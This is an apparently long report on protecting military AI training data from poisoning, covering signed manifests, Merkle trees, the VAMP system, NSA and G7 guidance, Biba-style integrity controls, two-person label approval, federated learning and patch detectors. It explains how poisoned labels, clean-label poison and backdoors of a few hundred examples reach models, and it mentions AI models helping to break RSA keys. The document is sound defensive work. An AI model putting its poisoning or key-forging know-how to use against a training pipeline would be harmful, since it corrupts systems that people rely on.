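Many poisoning attacks change a picture or label after an honest copy exists. An intruder may edit files in an archive, or the new owner of an expired web domain may swap one photograph for another. Authentication, which checks data against a signed record of their earlier state, can expose such changes even when the altered pictures look normal.

### Why not just look for the poison?

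Stokes, England and Kane (2021) of Microsoft Research argued for authentication in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. Some detectors examine a finished model for signs of poisoning, while others screen the data during training. Both rely on statistics, so they sometimes flag clean data and sometimes miss poisoned data.

When poison is rare, even a good detector can flag far more clean frames than poisoned ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90 per cent of poisoned frames and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. In an archive of five million frames with 250 poisoned, it would flag 225 of those and about 50,000 clean frames, and miss the other 25. Human reviewers would have to sort through the flagged frames, and clean-label poison would look normal to them. If the owner had recorded a hash of every frame before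 the attack, comparing hashes would identify exactly the 250 altered frames.

Accuracy tests can miss poison as well. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84 per cent of the recordings and trucks under 3 per cent. After Dahme changed 48 truck labels to "car", the model mistook 95.7 per cent of test trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Failing completely on one class can lower overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the test data, so the drop is easy to overlook when the class is rare.

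The experiment is less alarming than it first looks, because the 48 false labels covered about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. If the clean model recognised trucks well, the poisoning should have lowered overall accuracy by roughly 2.6 points. Perhaps the model was already poor at trucks, or chance gains on other classes hid the loss. Dahme concludes that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence, but also accepts that measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal the false labels.

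### Hashes, signatures, manifests and logs

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code called a hash. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash has to cover the label as well as the image, because label flipping leaves the image unchanged.

A hash stored next to the data does little against an intruder, who can alter the picture and then replace the hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the new hash. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues a certificate linking the public key to a named person or office.

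The owner usually puts the hashes in a manifest with the dataset's source and history, and signs the whole manifest. But a dishonest owner could sign a second version and throw the first away. An append-only log makes that harder, because people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that somebody could edit ordinary computer logs, or regenerate them after training, without leaving a trace. The system it describes condenses batches of log entries into a single hash and publishes the hash on a blockchain, a shared public record, while the entries stay private. An army could publish the hash of a secret archive in the same way without revealing any pictures.

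People outside the organisation that runs the log need to keep copies of its summary hashes, because an administrator who controlled the log and every copy could rewrite them all. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) enters signed manifests in such a log, and its protection holds only if someone exports and preserves these hashes. *Sentry* (2025) builds on Sigstore, a signing system with a log of signatures and signers' identities, to authenticate datasets and models. An intelligence service would probably want a private version, since a list of who signed which dataset would be useful to an enemy.

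### Five million frames under one signature

The owner of a large archive can protect every frame with one signature by arranging the hashes in a tree, known as a Merkle tree. The computer first makes a hash, called a leaf, for each frame. Dahme's leaves also cover the processed version of each sound recording. A simpler version for pictures would be

leaf_i = SHA-256(id_i ‖ y_i ‖ h_i),

where id_i is the frame's number, y_i its label, h_i the hash of the picture, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The computer then joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns five million hashes into 2.5 million. It repeats this until one hash remains, the root, and the owner signs that. Changing any label changes its leaf, every hash above it and the root.

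To show that one frame belongs to the signed set, the owner supplies the sibling hash at each level of the tree along the frame's path to the root. The recipient combines these with the frame's own leaf, one level at a time, and checks that the result matches the signed root. According to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), this takes log₂ n hashes for n items, rounded up. Five million frames fall between 2²² (about 4.2 million) and 2²³ (about 8.4 million), so they need at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes at 32 bytes each.

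| Items in the set | Hashes needed for one item, at most | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,456 (the TNO vehicle pictures) | 11 | 352 bytes |
| 5 million | 23 | 736 bytes |
| 20 million | 25 | 800 bytes |
| 2.3 billion (LAION-2B-en) | 32 | 1,024 bytes |

An engineer who receives a single frame can therefore check it without seeing the rest of the archive. But to show that a training set contains no extra frames from elsewhere, the engineer has to check every frame, or rebuild the whole tree and compare roots. If each frame is two megabytes and the computer hashes a gigabyte a second, rebuilding takes just under three hours. Storing the entire tree takes about 320 megabytes, and if the roots differ, the engineer can find the changed frames by comparing the old and new trees level by level.

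### How Microsoft's VAMP works

Stokes and colleagues built a system called VAMP by adapting an earlier Microsoft design for authenticating news photographs and video. They built it because developers copied training datasets widely, and publishers rarely offered more than a hash on a website, made with the old MD5 function.

The creator of a dataset first computes hashes of the data and labels, puts them in a manifest and signs it. The manifest can sit inside the dataset file, but this may break existing training programs, so VAMP also allows a separate file or an online database. A separate manifest for training.csv, for example, would be training.csv.man in the same folder.

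A small dataset needs only one hash. For a large one, VAMP divides the file into chunks and hashes each one, so several processors can share the checking. A training program that receives its data as a stream can also check each chunk as it arrives. Models usually train on small batches of examples, and VAMP can match the chunks to these batches even when their lengths vary. But developers often choose the batch size by experiment, so the dataset's creator may have to compute a separate set of hashes for every size they might try.

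VAMP then links the manifests in a graph. A vehicle detector's manifest would point to the manifests of its training pictures, its training software and the pretrained model it started from. The pretrained model's manifest would point to its own data. An investigator can follow these links back to the original sources, or forwards to find every model that used a bad dataset.

Before training, the developer verifies the signatures on the data and software, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifests. Training starts only if everything matches. Checking the software guards against an insider who tampers with the program that crops the pictures. The developer signs the finished model, and whoever deploys it repeats the check. The manifests also go into a shared ledger that preserves the order of publication, because a signer could set a computer's clock to a false date.

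All of this depends on Stokes and colleagues' assumption that the computers' operating systems, the VAMP service, the software tools and the certificate authorities are secure. They call this reasonable because they designed and manage VAMP with security as the main consideration. That may be true of a service run by Microsoft, but it is much less convincing for a labelling contractor's laptops or a drone's ground station. If malware altered a frame before the first hash, the altered version would get a valid signature and pass every later check.

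They report no trial against an attacker either, and claim to mitigate only one class of poisoning. Dahme did show that a poisoned list of labels produced a different root and made the program abort, but this confirms only that the mechanism works once an honest record exists.

### The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners

*AI Data Security*, which the NSA published with its American and foreign partners in May 2025, turns these ideas into practical advice. It is aimed partly at defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, but it isn't binding. The press release from NSA (2025) says only that such organisations "are encouraged to adopt" the practices, and the document comes "as is", without any warranty. To enforce the practices, a defence ministry would have to write them into its contracts or regulations.

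The first three of the ten general practices in the NSA guidance concern provenance, hashes and signatures. It recommends a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger, so that no single person or organisation can manipulate the data unnoticed. Somebody should sign the original data, and anyone who revises them should sign the revision. Organisations that take in outside data should verify them as far as possible, then sign them on arrival.

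The guidance's most practical advice is that an engineer who resizes, crops or flips a picture and keeps the result should store it as a new entry with a note of the change. Without this record, a hash check can't distinguish honest editing from tampering, because both change the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the same problem with resized web pictures in CC-3M.

Keeping three edited versions of every frame would turn five million entries into 20 million. The proof for one frame would grow by only two hashes, but the pictures would need far more storage. According to the guidance, organisations may have to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only database. They could delete the picture but keep its hash and description, though nobody could then inspect the original. Temporary changes, such as a random flip during training, don't need an entry, but the software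 that makes them still needs protection, which VAMP's signed software would provide.

Each training run should begin by checking the database's certificate. The guidance says to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. This is sensible, but an intruder could halt training just by damaging a few files. A hash tree would shorten the audit by showing which entries had changed.

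Elsewhere, the document gives outdated advice to add enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues found a few months later that clean data barely diluted the backdoors they planted in language models. The advice may still help against plain label flipping.

### Content credentials in 2026

The NSA guidance also recommends content credentials, which are signed records attached to a media file that describe its origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, maintains the specification, which had reached version 2.4 when C2PA published its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). The specification covers common formats for photographs, video, sound and documents, and can record edits such as cropping and resizing. The US Defense Department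 already displays the credentials on DVIDS, its public site for military photographs and video.

Adoption is growing from a small base. C2PA began testing products for conformance in June 2025, and by mid-May 2026 it had passed 54 products from 31 companies, with others waiting. Other products may follow the specification without having been tested, but their credentials may not work everywhere.

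Software that checks a file can give two positive results. "Valid" means that the file and its credentials are intact, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of trusted signers. An attacker with a home-made certificate might therefore get a valid result for a poisoned picture, so a military program should accept only trusted results, preferably using its own list of signers. According to C2PA (2025), a similar list covers the services that supply trusted timestamps.

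The bigger problem is that the credentials are easy to remove. Taking a screenshot, or exporting the picture through a program that removes metadata, can strip them. The checking software then can't distinguish the picture from one that never had credentials. C2PA suggests backing them up with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the pixels, but warns that attackers can defeat watermarks and that fingerprints match only approximately.

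Training pipelines routinely resize and re-export pictures, so the credentials may not last beyond the first stage. They seem most useful when pictures enter an archive, which could check them and record the result in its own signed manifest. A navigation dataset would need such a manifest in any case to protect its position logs and sensor readings along with the video.

### Bills of materials for AI

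A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems, drawn up by the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries with the European Commission. For each dataset, the list should include a hash, the sources, the collection method, the cleaning and labelling steps, the labelling software, and whether the data relate to national security. The list's author should sign it.

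Organisations that buy a model could use such a list to check whether its training data came from a source they distrust. But the list is less detailed about data than about models. It has an entry for the function that produced a model's hash but none for the function that produced a dataset's hash, so nobody can be sure of recomputing the dataset's hash. It also describes a single hash over the dataset file, which would show that something had changed but not which of five million frames.

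The G7 document is voluntary and states that a bill of materials isn't enough to secure a supply chain without other security tools. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the document with parallel duties under the EU AI Act that will be binding once in effect. Those duties matter little for weapons, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

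CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and others, updated the general list for all software in July 2026, adding hashes and the author's signature. It doesn't create new requirements either, and it lets a list leave out files that aren't code, which could include the training data. A buyer who wants to know about the data should therefore ask for the AI version too.

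The general list does contain one rule that would be valuable for military data. Authors should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. A contractor who writes "withheld" can probably answer the question for someone with the right clearance, whereas "unknown" means nobody can vouch for the data.

Proving where data came from is harder on military networks, because developers may collect data, train models and deploy them on systems that are not connected to each other. *TAIBOM* (2025), a framework with a set of software tools, proposes a bill of materials that carries statements about integrity across these gaps, from the dataset through training to use. Those statements would be only as reliable as the people and computers that produced them.

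### What a signature can't show

A signature shows which key signed the data and that the data haven't changed since, but not that the data are true. If an enemy parks decoy guns where a drone will film them, the drone's camera can sign a genuine recording of a false scene. A false position from a spoofed satellite receiver can also carry a valid signature. Similarly, according to the NSA guidance, content credentials give context but can't by themselves establish whether content is true.

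A bribed labeller is harder to guard against than an intruder because the labeller is supposed to add labels. If the labeller marks a tank as a truck and signs the entry, the false label becomes part of the official record. Dahme's threat model includes a compromised labelling company, but hashing would stop that company only if it changed labels after somebody else had signed the correct ones.

Signatures still have some value against insiders. If each labeller signs their own work and one turns out to be working for the enemy, investigators can find everything that person labelled. Fear of being identified may deter some people, but it would do less to deter a foreign agent who expected to leave the country before anybody noticed.

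A stolen private key lets an attacker sign poisoned data as if it came from the rightful owner. The owner can revoke the certificate after discovering the theft, but then has to decide which older signatures to trust. Suppose a thief took the key on 1 March and the owner found out on 1 June. Without a log, everything signed with that key is suspect, because the thief could have put an earlier date on a new signature. If an outside log recorded each signature as it was made, and the owner knows when the theft happened, the owner needs to re-examine only the signatures from those three months.

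Authentication protects well against changes made after data is honestly signed, but poorly against data falsified before signing. Signing early, ideally inside the camera, leaves less time for tampering. But a camera can't sign labels that people add later, and several of the easiest attacks target labels.

### Archives without a record

Many useful datasets predate these practices. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found that licence and attribution information was missing or ambiguous across widely used text collections. Language models may help reconstruct part of a dataset's history, but the paper advises caution because they can invent details or confirm what the investigator already believes. Signing a made-up history would be worse than recording that part of the history is unknown.

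Signing an old archive protects it only against later changes, and any poison already inside gets a valid signature too. If independent copies survive, for instance on backup tapes stored years ago, an army can compare them with the archive. Frames that match across copies probably haven't changed since the copies were made. The manifest should list the origin of all other frames as unknown, so that developers can give them less weight or filter them out by source.

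Discarding all data without a record of its origin would be safest, but armed forces are already short of labelled images, and images of rare vehicles and past conflicts may exist only in old archives. A reasonable compromise is to train on undocumented data where it is irreplaceable and keep it out of the tests used to decide whether a model is fit for service.

### When old signatures become forgeable

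Signatures on old archives may no longer prove where the data came from, because methods of forging signatures improve. An RSA public key, a common type, contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number can work out the private key and use it to forge signatures.

AI has recently made short RSA keys easier to break. Ivezic (2026) describes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* how an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number in September 2026. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, which makes signatures made with those keys cheaper to forge. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain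 secure.

A forger can sometimes fake an RSA signature without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a technique that is practical against 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer ones in some uses. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, gives a figure of four billion requests for one forgery. If those requests have to go to the device that holds the private key, as seems likely, destroying a retired key would prevent this kind of forgery, but not factoring, which needs only the public key.

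Doubts about the security of 2048-bit RSA keys grew at the end of November. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims that somebody had broken them. Anonymous sources had also told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, though it was unclear whether this was related to the RSA rumours. These reports don't confirm a break, but they are a good reason not to rely on RSA alone for records that must last for decades.

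Quantum computers are the longer-standing worry, because a large enough one could factor any RSA key in use. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the estimated size of the machine needed to factor a 2048-bit key fell from a billion physical qubits (its basic units) in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. The paper's own newer estimate is lower still. Dahme calls the danger for training data "harvest now, forge later," in which an attacker collects signed manifests today and forges matching ones once such a machine exists.

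The NSA guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures and cites two American standards. One, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other relies only on hash functions.

New schemes can have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a later quantum-resistant standard, that halved its effective key size. The company's Mythos model found the attack in 60 hours for $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Nobody relies on HAWK yet, and ML-DSA rests on a different lattice problem. Still, an archive's owner could sign the root with both American standards, so a forger would have to break two unrelated schemes. With a hash tree, this would take two signatures for the whole archive rather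 than ten million.

If an image archive was signed years ago with a 1024-bit key, the signature no longer proves much by itself. The weak key doesn't mean the images have changed, since an attacker would still need to replace the stored files or pass off a forged copy as the original. The owner should compare the archive with independent copies or hashes before signing it again, because otherwise they could put a strong new signature on a forgery.

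The hashes may well outlast the signatures. Dahme notes that SHA-256 would remain secure against known quantum attacks, so a root that an outside log recorded in 2016 would still show what the archive contained then, even if anyone could forge the root's RSA signature. MD5 hashes are less reliable, because an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same hash, submit the harmless one and later replace it with the poisoned one. An owner whose only record uses MD5 should add SHA-256 hashes while trustworthy copies still exist to check them against.

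## Restricting who can read and change training data

A labeller with a valid key can still sign a false label. Armed forces can reduce that risk by letting fewer people add or change data. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with write access has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of working for an enemy or losing control of an account. Among 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one such case is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Among 50, it is 5 per cent. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a foreign intelligence service that learned who the 50 were would concentrate on them.

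A smaller staff still needs rules about which data each person and program may read or change. The standard starting points are still two sets of rules from the 1970s, which conflict with each other.

### Bell–LaPadula: keeping secrets in

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical account of computer security at MITRE, an American research organisation. Their model deals with subjects, which are programs running on behalf of users, and objects, such as files. Each has a security level, sl, such as Unclassified or Secret. In its simplest form the model has two rules:

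s may read o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s)

s may write to o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o).

The first rule forbids "reading up", so an Unclassified program can't open a Secret file. The second forbids "writing down". Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the same work, explained that a program that can read a Secret file while writing to an Unclassified one might copy secrets across, which would make the Unclassified file's label wrong. Bell exempted trusted programs from the second rule if somebody had shown that they wouldn't mix information in this way.

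Neither rule stops information from moving upwards, the direction in which poisoned data from open sources travels. A Secret training program may read any public dataset. An Unclassified program may add pictures to a Secret archive that it can't read, although stricter versions of the model prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, points out that a program must read a secret before leaking it but can introduce bad data without reading anything.

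### Biba: keeping bad data out

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, turned the rules round. Computer scientists call the result the Biba model, after the report's author. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy level can't meet both needs. The Biba model therefore adds an integrity level, il, based on the damage that sabotage of the data would do, rather than the damage from disclosure. The strict version has these rules:

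s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)

s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

The second rule stops an untrusted program from altering trusted data. The first rule, which restricts reading, is less intuitive because reading a file doesn't change it. It guards against indirect sabotage, which MITRE compares to poison hidden in food. Someone who adds a bad picture to a public dataset can damage the army's model without touching it, because the army's own training program reads the picture. The rule also covers software, since running a program means reading its instructions. A trusted training program therefore couldn't use an unvetted library to crop its images.

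Applied to a training pipeline, the two rules form a chain:

il(model) ≤ il(training program) ≤ il(cleaned dataset) ≤ il(cleaning program) ≤ il(original picture).

A model's integrity level can't be higher than that of the lowest-rated picture it learned from. This is a strong guarantee, but it holds only if people assign the levels correctly, because a poisoned picture marked "high" passes every test.

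### One open dataset under both sets of rules

Suppose developers want to add 10,000 pictures from an open vehicle dataset to the training data for a Secret recognition model. The dataset is Unclassified and has low integrity because strangers contributed to it. The training program and the army's own archive are Secret and have high integrity.

| Action | Bell–LaPadula | Strict Biba |
|---|---|---|
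| The training program reads the open dataset | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The training program writes to the open dataset | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A stranger's program reads the Secret archive | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A stranger's program adds pictures to the Secret archive | Allowed | Forbidden |

Each model permits what the other forbids. Ray (2018), in a computer security course at Colorado State University, concludes that a single label can't serve both purposes, because no information could then move between levels. With two independent labels, a file can be both Unclassified and high-integrity. These labels suit a checked copy of the open dataset, which anyone may read but few may change. The training program can use such a copy without breaking either model's rules.

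The "upgrade" step copies low-integrity data to the high-integrity level. Strict Biba forbids a program from reading low-integrity data and writing high-integrity data, so the program that makes the copy needs an exemption like the one Bell gave to trusted programs. Bell's exemption depended on a demonstration that the program was safe. Here, someone would have to demonstrate that no poison gets through, which nobody can do for 10,000 photographs, least of all against clean-label poisoning. An upgrade can therefore only mean that named people accepted the data after certain checks, and the manifest should list those checks.

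MITRE considered two looser policies that avoid the upgrade. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to the lowest level of anything it has read. A training program that opened the web pictures could no longer write its model to a store of high-integrity models. Since military developers often start from public pretrained models, nearly everything they built would fall to the lowest level. The ring policy also lets a program read anything, but makes the program responsible for validating what it reads. This is probably closest to ordinary practice in machine learning, but it requires every training program to get the checks right, whereas an upgrade step puts them in one place.

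MITRE recommended the strict policy, while accepting that some users would find it too cumbersome. It also described a version of the low-water mark that only records the lowest integrity level of anything that could have influenced a file, without blocking access. This record would be easy to add to a model's bill of materials. A buyer who saw "low" beside a vehicle detector would know that unvetted pictures, or an unvetted pretrained model, could have influenced the detector.

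### Separate stores and narrow permissions

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends dividing development data into areas with different access rights. External data go into one area, data engineers process them in another, and training takes place in a third. Data that a system collects in operation have their own area, so new drone footage wouldn't flow straight into the next training round.

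In a military version, raw pictures would enter a low-integrity store, and only the upgrade program could write to the approved store. Training would use the approved copy, so an attacker could not affect it by changing the public data after the army had approved them, for example by buying an expired web domain. If someone had poisoned the dataset before approval, the separation would only ensure that the pictures were checked.

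Folders need as much protection as the files in them. A training program that opens a folder called "approved" will use whatever folder has that name, so anyone who can rename folders can substitute another dataset without editing a picture. MITRE therefore required a folder to have at least the integrity level of everything inside it. In the system that Bell and MITRE were describing, anyone with write access to a folder could also decide who could open its contents. MITRE concluded that lists of permitted users give only limited protection where staff turnover is rapid and people share data widely, conditions that also apply to a large labelling contract.

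Write access should also be limited to what each job requires. A labeller needs to change the labels on assigned pictures but not the pictures themselves or anybody else's labels. The program that receives drone footage needs to add files but not edit old ones. OWASP observes that engineers who build applications may need to see the data but not change them. The storage system has to support such distinctions, because one that grants access only to whole files can't protect part of a file while leaving the rest editable.

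Narrow permissions work best against bulk tampering through a stolen account. If a labeller has access to only 10,000 of five million frames, someone who steals that labeller's password can alter at most 0.2 per cent of the archive, far less than an attack that needs 30 per cent would require. But 10,000 is 40 times the 250 examples that were enough to plant a backdoor in language models, so permissions alone don't rule out an attack that needs only a small fixed number of examples.

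### Two people for each label change

Two-person approval is meant to counter that smaller attack. A labeller's proposed change to an approved label takes effect only when a second person agrees. Biba's levels can't enforce this, because two labellers doing the same job have the same level. The system needs a separate rule that nobody may approve their own change, though someone who proposes changes can still approve other people's.

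Suppose 5 per cent of labellers work for the enemy and the software picks each approver at random. To get 250 false labels approved by accomplices, the enemy's labellers would have to propose about 5,000, of which about 4,750 would go to honest colleagues. Even if most of those colleagues were careless, somebody would probably notice. If proposers can choose their approvers, this protection is lost, because two accomplices can approve each other's labels. An administrator who can create accounts could do the same alone by using two accounts.

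Staff time limits how far an army can extend the method. If labellers changed 1 per cent of five million approved labels in a year, and each approval took a minute, approving the changes would take about 830 hours. Checking every first label in the same way would take 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working for a year. An army might give first labels a second check only in the classes where mistakes matter most, such as rare military vehicles.

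Two-person approval stops a lone insider who uses dirty labels. It does little against clean-label poisoning or against a decoy that fools both people.

### Checking every request, and shielding the computation

The NSA guidance recommends zero trust, in which the system checks the user, the device and the permission for every request, wherever it comes from. Many networks instead check users only at the edge and trust whatever is already inside. MITRE's design in the 1970s applied the zero-trust principle before it had that name. It relied on a "reference monitor", a component that had to check every access, resist tampering and provably follow the policy.

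Zero trust is designed to stop an intruder who has broken into one machine from reaching the archive. It doesn't stop a labeller who poisons data using only legitimate requests. It also fails if the intruder takes over the software that checks requests, which is why the reported intrusion into the control plane of the Air Force's Cloud One was so worrying.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that the computer's other software, including its operating system, can't read or alter. Training inside one would stop a dishonest administrator or cloud company from tampering with the data during the run. OWASP suggests using this kind of protection to hide training data even from the engineers who build the model. That would reduce leaks, but those engineers are the people most likely to notice that a set of tank pictures looks odd. An enclave also wouldn't stop the model from being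 trained on poisoned pictures that went in through the approved route.

Access rules for people have to cover their tools as well. OWASP warns that data-processing libraries running in the development environment may be able to reach the training data. Such a library usually runs with the permissions of whoever started it, so an unvetted library can read and change whatever the vetted engineer running it can. The AI agents that Hershkovitz counts as insiders raise the same problem, and each should have its own account with narrow permissions rather than using an engineer's.

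### Vetting and logs

Background checks keep out anonymous online workers and agents with a weak cover story. They are less suited to finding someone who passed honestly and took a bribe later. Security clearances exist mainly to protect secrets, and MITRE assumed that a person who could be trusted not to disclose information was also unlikely to sabotage it. That assumption seems reasonable for foreign agents, who might do either, but it is weaker for an aggrieved employee, who might be willing to corrupt a dataset but not to sell a secret.

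Armed forces often depend on a contractor to vet the people who label their training data. Guidance from the NSA and its allies, summarised in TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, advises organisations to assess suppliers' security practices, keep monitoring them and write audit rights into contracts. Without those rights, an army has to rely on the contractor's account of who is labelling its images.

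Access logs, like the logs of signed manifests, need outside copies so that they can expose an administrator who alters a picture and deletes the record. Auditing can reveal a change to training data before it affects a model, because weeks or months may pass before the next training run. MITRE's view that auditing prevents nothing and gives notice only after the event understates this benefit. OWASP suggests watching for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours, but a careful insider would make changes during normal hours.

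### What the Pentagon has disclosed

Most public evidence from the United States consists of instructions, which don't show what programmes actually do. DoD's (2025) guide for its AI systems ties their protection to the department's existing rules on cybersecurity risk. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, part of that year's defence authorisation law, then went further by requiring a departmental security policy for AI and machine learning. According to Legis1, which tracks legislation, the policy was due within 180 days and must address data poisoning and unauthorised access.

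U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning in supply chains and adversarial tampering. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the department must then add the framework to its procurement rules and its certification scheme for contractors. The firm says the requirements apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A company that only labels images might argue that it does none of these, which would leave a gap in the framework's coverage.

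Another section of the law sets up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where the department can train and test AI, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). This isolation would keep many outsiders away from the training run, but developers would still have to bring data in.

The most informative document may be a review of how the department secures its AI, including the gaps it has found. It was due to reach Congress by 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. An outsider can't tell from the laws whether a labeller working on Maven, for example, can change an approved label alone.

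Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the NSA guidance, so it has endorsed zero trust, enclaves and access controls. This doesn't show that British forces use them on training data.

### Insiders, secrecy and narrow data

Restricting access leaves some insiders in place and gives each of them more power. If an army sends all outside data through one upgrade step, the staff who run it become the obvious people for an adversary to recruit. MITRE acknowledged that access rules protect a system from other systems but can't deal with one that is itself malicious or faulty, because that requires examining the program. Access rules also can't deal with upgrade staff who are malicious or make mistakes, so their work needs two-person approval more than anyone else's.

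A second objection is that secrecy also keeps out people who would report errors. Thousands of users may notice mislabelled tanks in a public dataset, but only a handful of people ever look at a secret one. An army could partly address this by letting many more of its own staff view the archive than change it, since protecting the data's integrity only requires restricting write access. Outsiders still could not check classified images, because a copy would help an enemy train a surrogate model.

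There is much less reason to hide the protective measures. *MTB 498*, a paper on Multics, the operating system for which MITRE adapted its rules, says the designers decided early that passwords could be secret but the security mechanisms could not. The system therefore had to withstand attackers who knew how it worked. An army could publish the rules for its upgrade step and invite outsiders to find weaknesses. It should perhaps withhold the exact thresholds of its automatic filters, since an attacker could adjust poisoned data to stay just below them.

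Developers worry most that approved data may be too narrow. A model trained only on pictures from one army's own drones may fail in unfamiliar terrain or weather. A strict rule could even help a poisoner whose attack depends on the share of poisoned frames. If the rule cut an archive from five million frames to 50,000, 250 poisoned frames that got past it would make up 0.5% of the training data instead of 0.005%. The smaller archive would also draw on fewer sources, so a single bad source would supply more of the training data. For most armies, a well-run upgrade step looks better than a ban on outside data.

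### Federated learning

Some developers try to avoid the central archive by using federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it on local data and sends back the changed weights. The server combines these into a new model and repeats the process. Allied air forces could train a shared vehicle detector this way without handing over any footage.

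According to OWASP, this makes it less likely that all of the data will leak at once but more likely that some will, because the data are stored in many places. A knowledgeable attacker who controls the server may also be able to reconstruct some of the pictures from the weights.

With federated learning, an intruder can no longer alter everybody's pictures in a single archive, but each participant becomes a target. Nobody at the centre can inspect the pictures, check their labels or run an upgrade step. A dishonest participant can also alter the weights it sends back without poisoning any pictures. In Biba's terms, every participant writes to the shared model, so the model deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy participant.

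When a server averages the changes that participants propose to a model, one participant can outweigh all the others. Suppose nine participants propose changing a weight by +0.1 and a tenth proposes −2.0. The average is (0.9 − 2.0)/10, or −0.11, so the weight decreases even though nine of the ten proposed increasing it. If the server took the median instead, the change would be +0.1 and the extreme value would have no effect.

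Taking the median can discard an unusual proposal that is honest. If the tenth participant were the only one with pictures of tanks in snow, the server would discard the knowledge that made that participant worth including. A patient attacker could also propose small changes that don't stand out.

Secrecy and integrity conflict here too. The NSA guidance lists federated learning as a privacy technique and recommends combining it with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets participants compute a joint result without revealing their individual contributions. If the server sees only the total, it can't reconstruct anyone's pictures from their weights, but it also can't see which participant sent −2.0. Researchers can build limits on each contribution into the cryptography, but this takes more computation. Allies who trust one another's honesty more than their network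 security might reasonably hide the contributions, while those who worry about a compromised partner would do better to let the server see them.

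## Inspecting data and testing models for poison

The main reason to inspect data and models is that inspection can catch poison that arrived properly signed. If a bribed labeller mislabels a picture, signatures and access logs do not show that the label is false, but inspectors may still find something odd in the picture, the label or the model trained on them. Inspection also suits downloaded models, whose training data the buyer may never see.

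The NSA guidance recommends running anomaly detection before training and cleaning the data again before every later training or fine-tuning run. How well this works depends on what the poison looks like and how much the attacker knows about the filter.

### AutoDetect

Liezenga and colleagues built a detector for one kind of poison, a visible patch on a picture. AutoDetect relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder that has practised only on ordinary photographs should rebuild grass and car doors fairly well and a garish printed square badly. The method works like this:

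1. Train the autoencoder on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, with each picture resized to 320 by 320 pixels.
2. Take some pictures from the dataset under inspection that are known to be clean, rebuild them, and measure the error at each pixel.
3. Average the errors over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, called a slice, and fit a bell curve to these averages.
4. Rebuild each new picture in the same way and find its worst slice.
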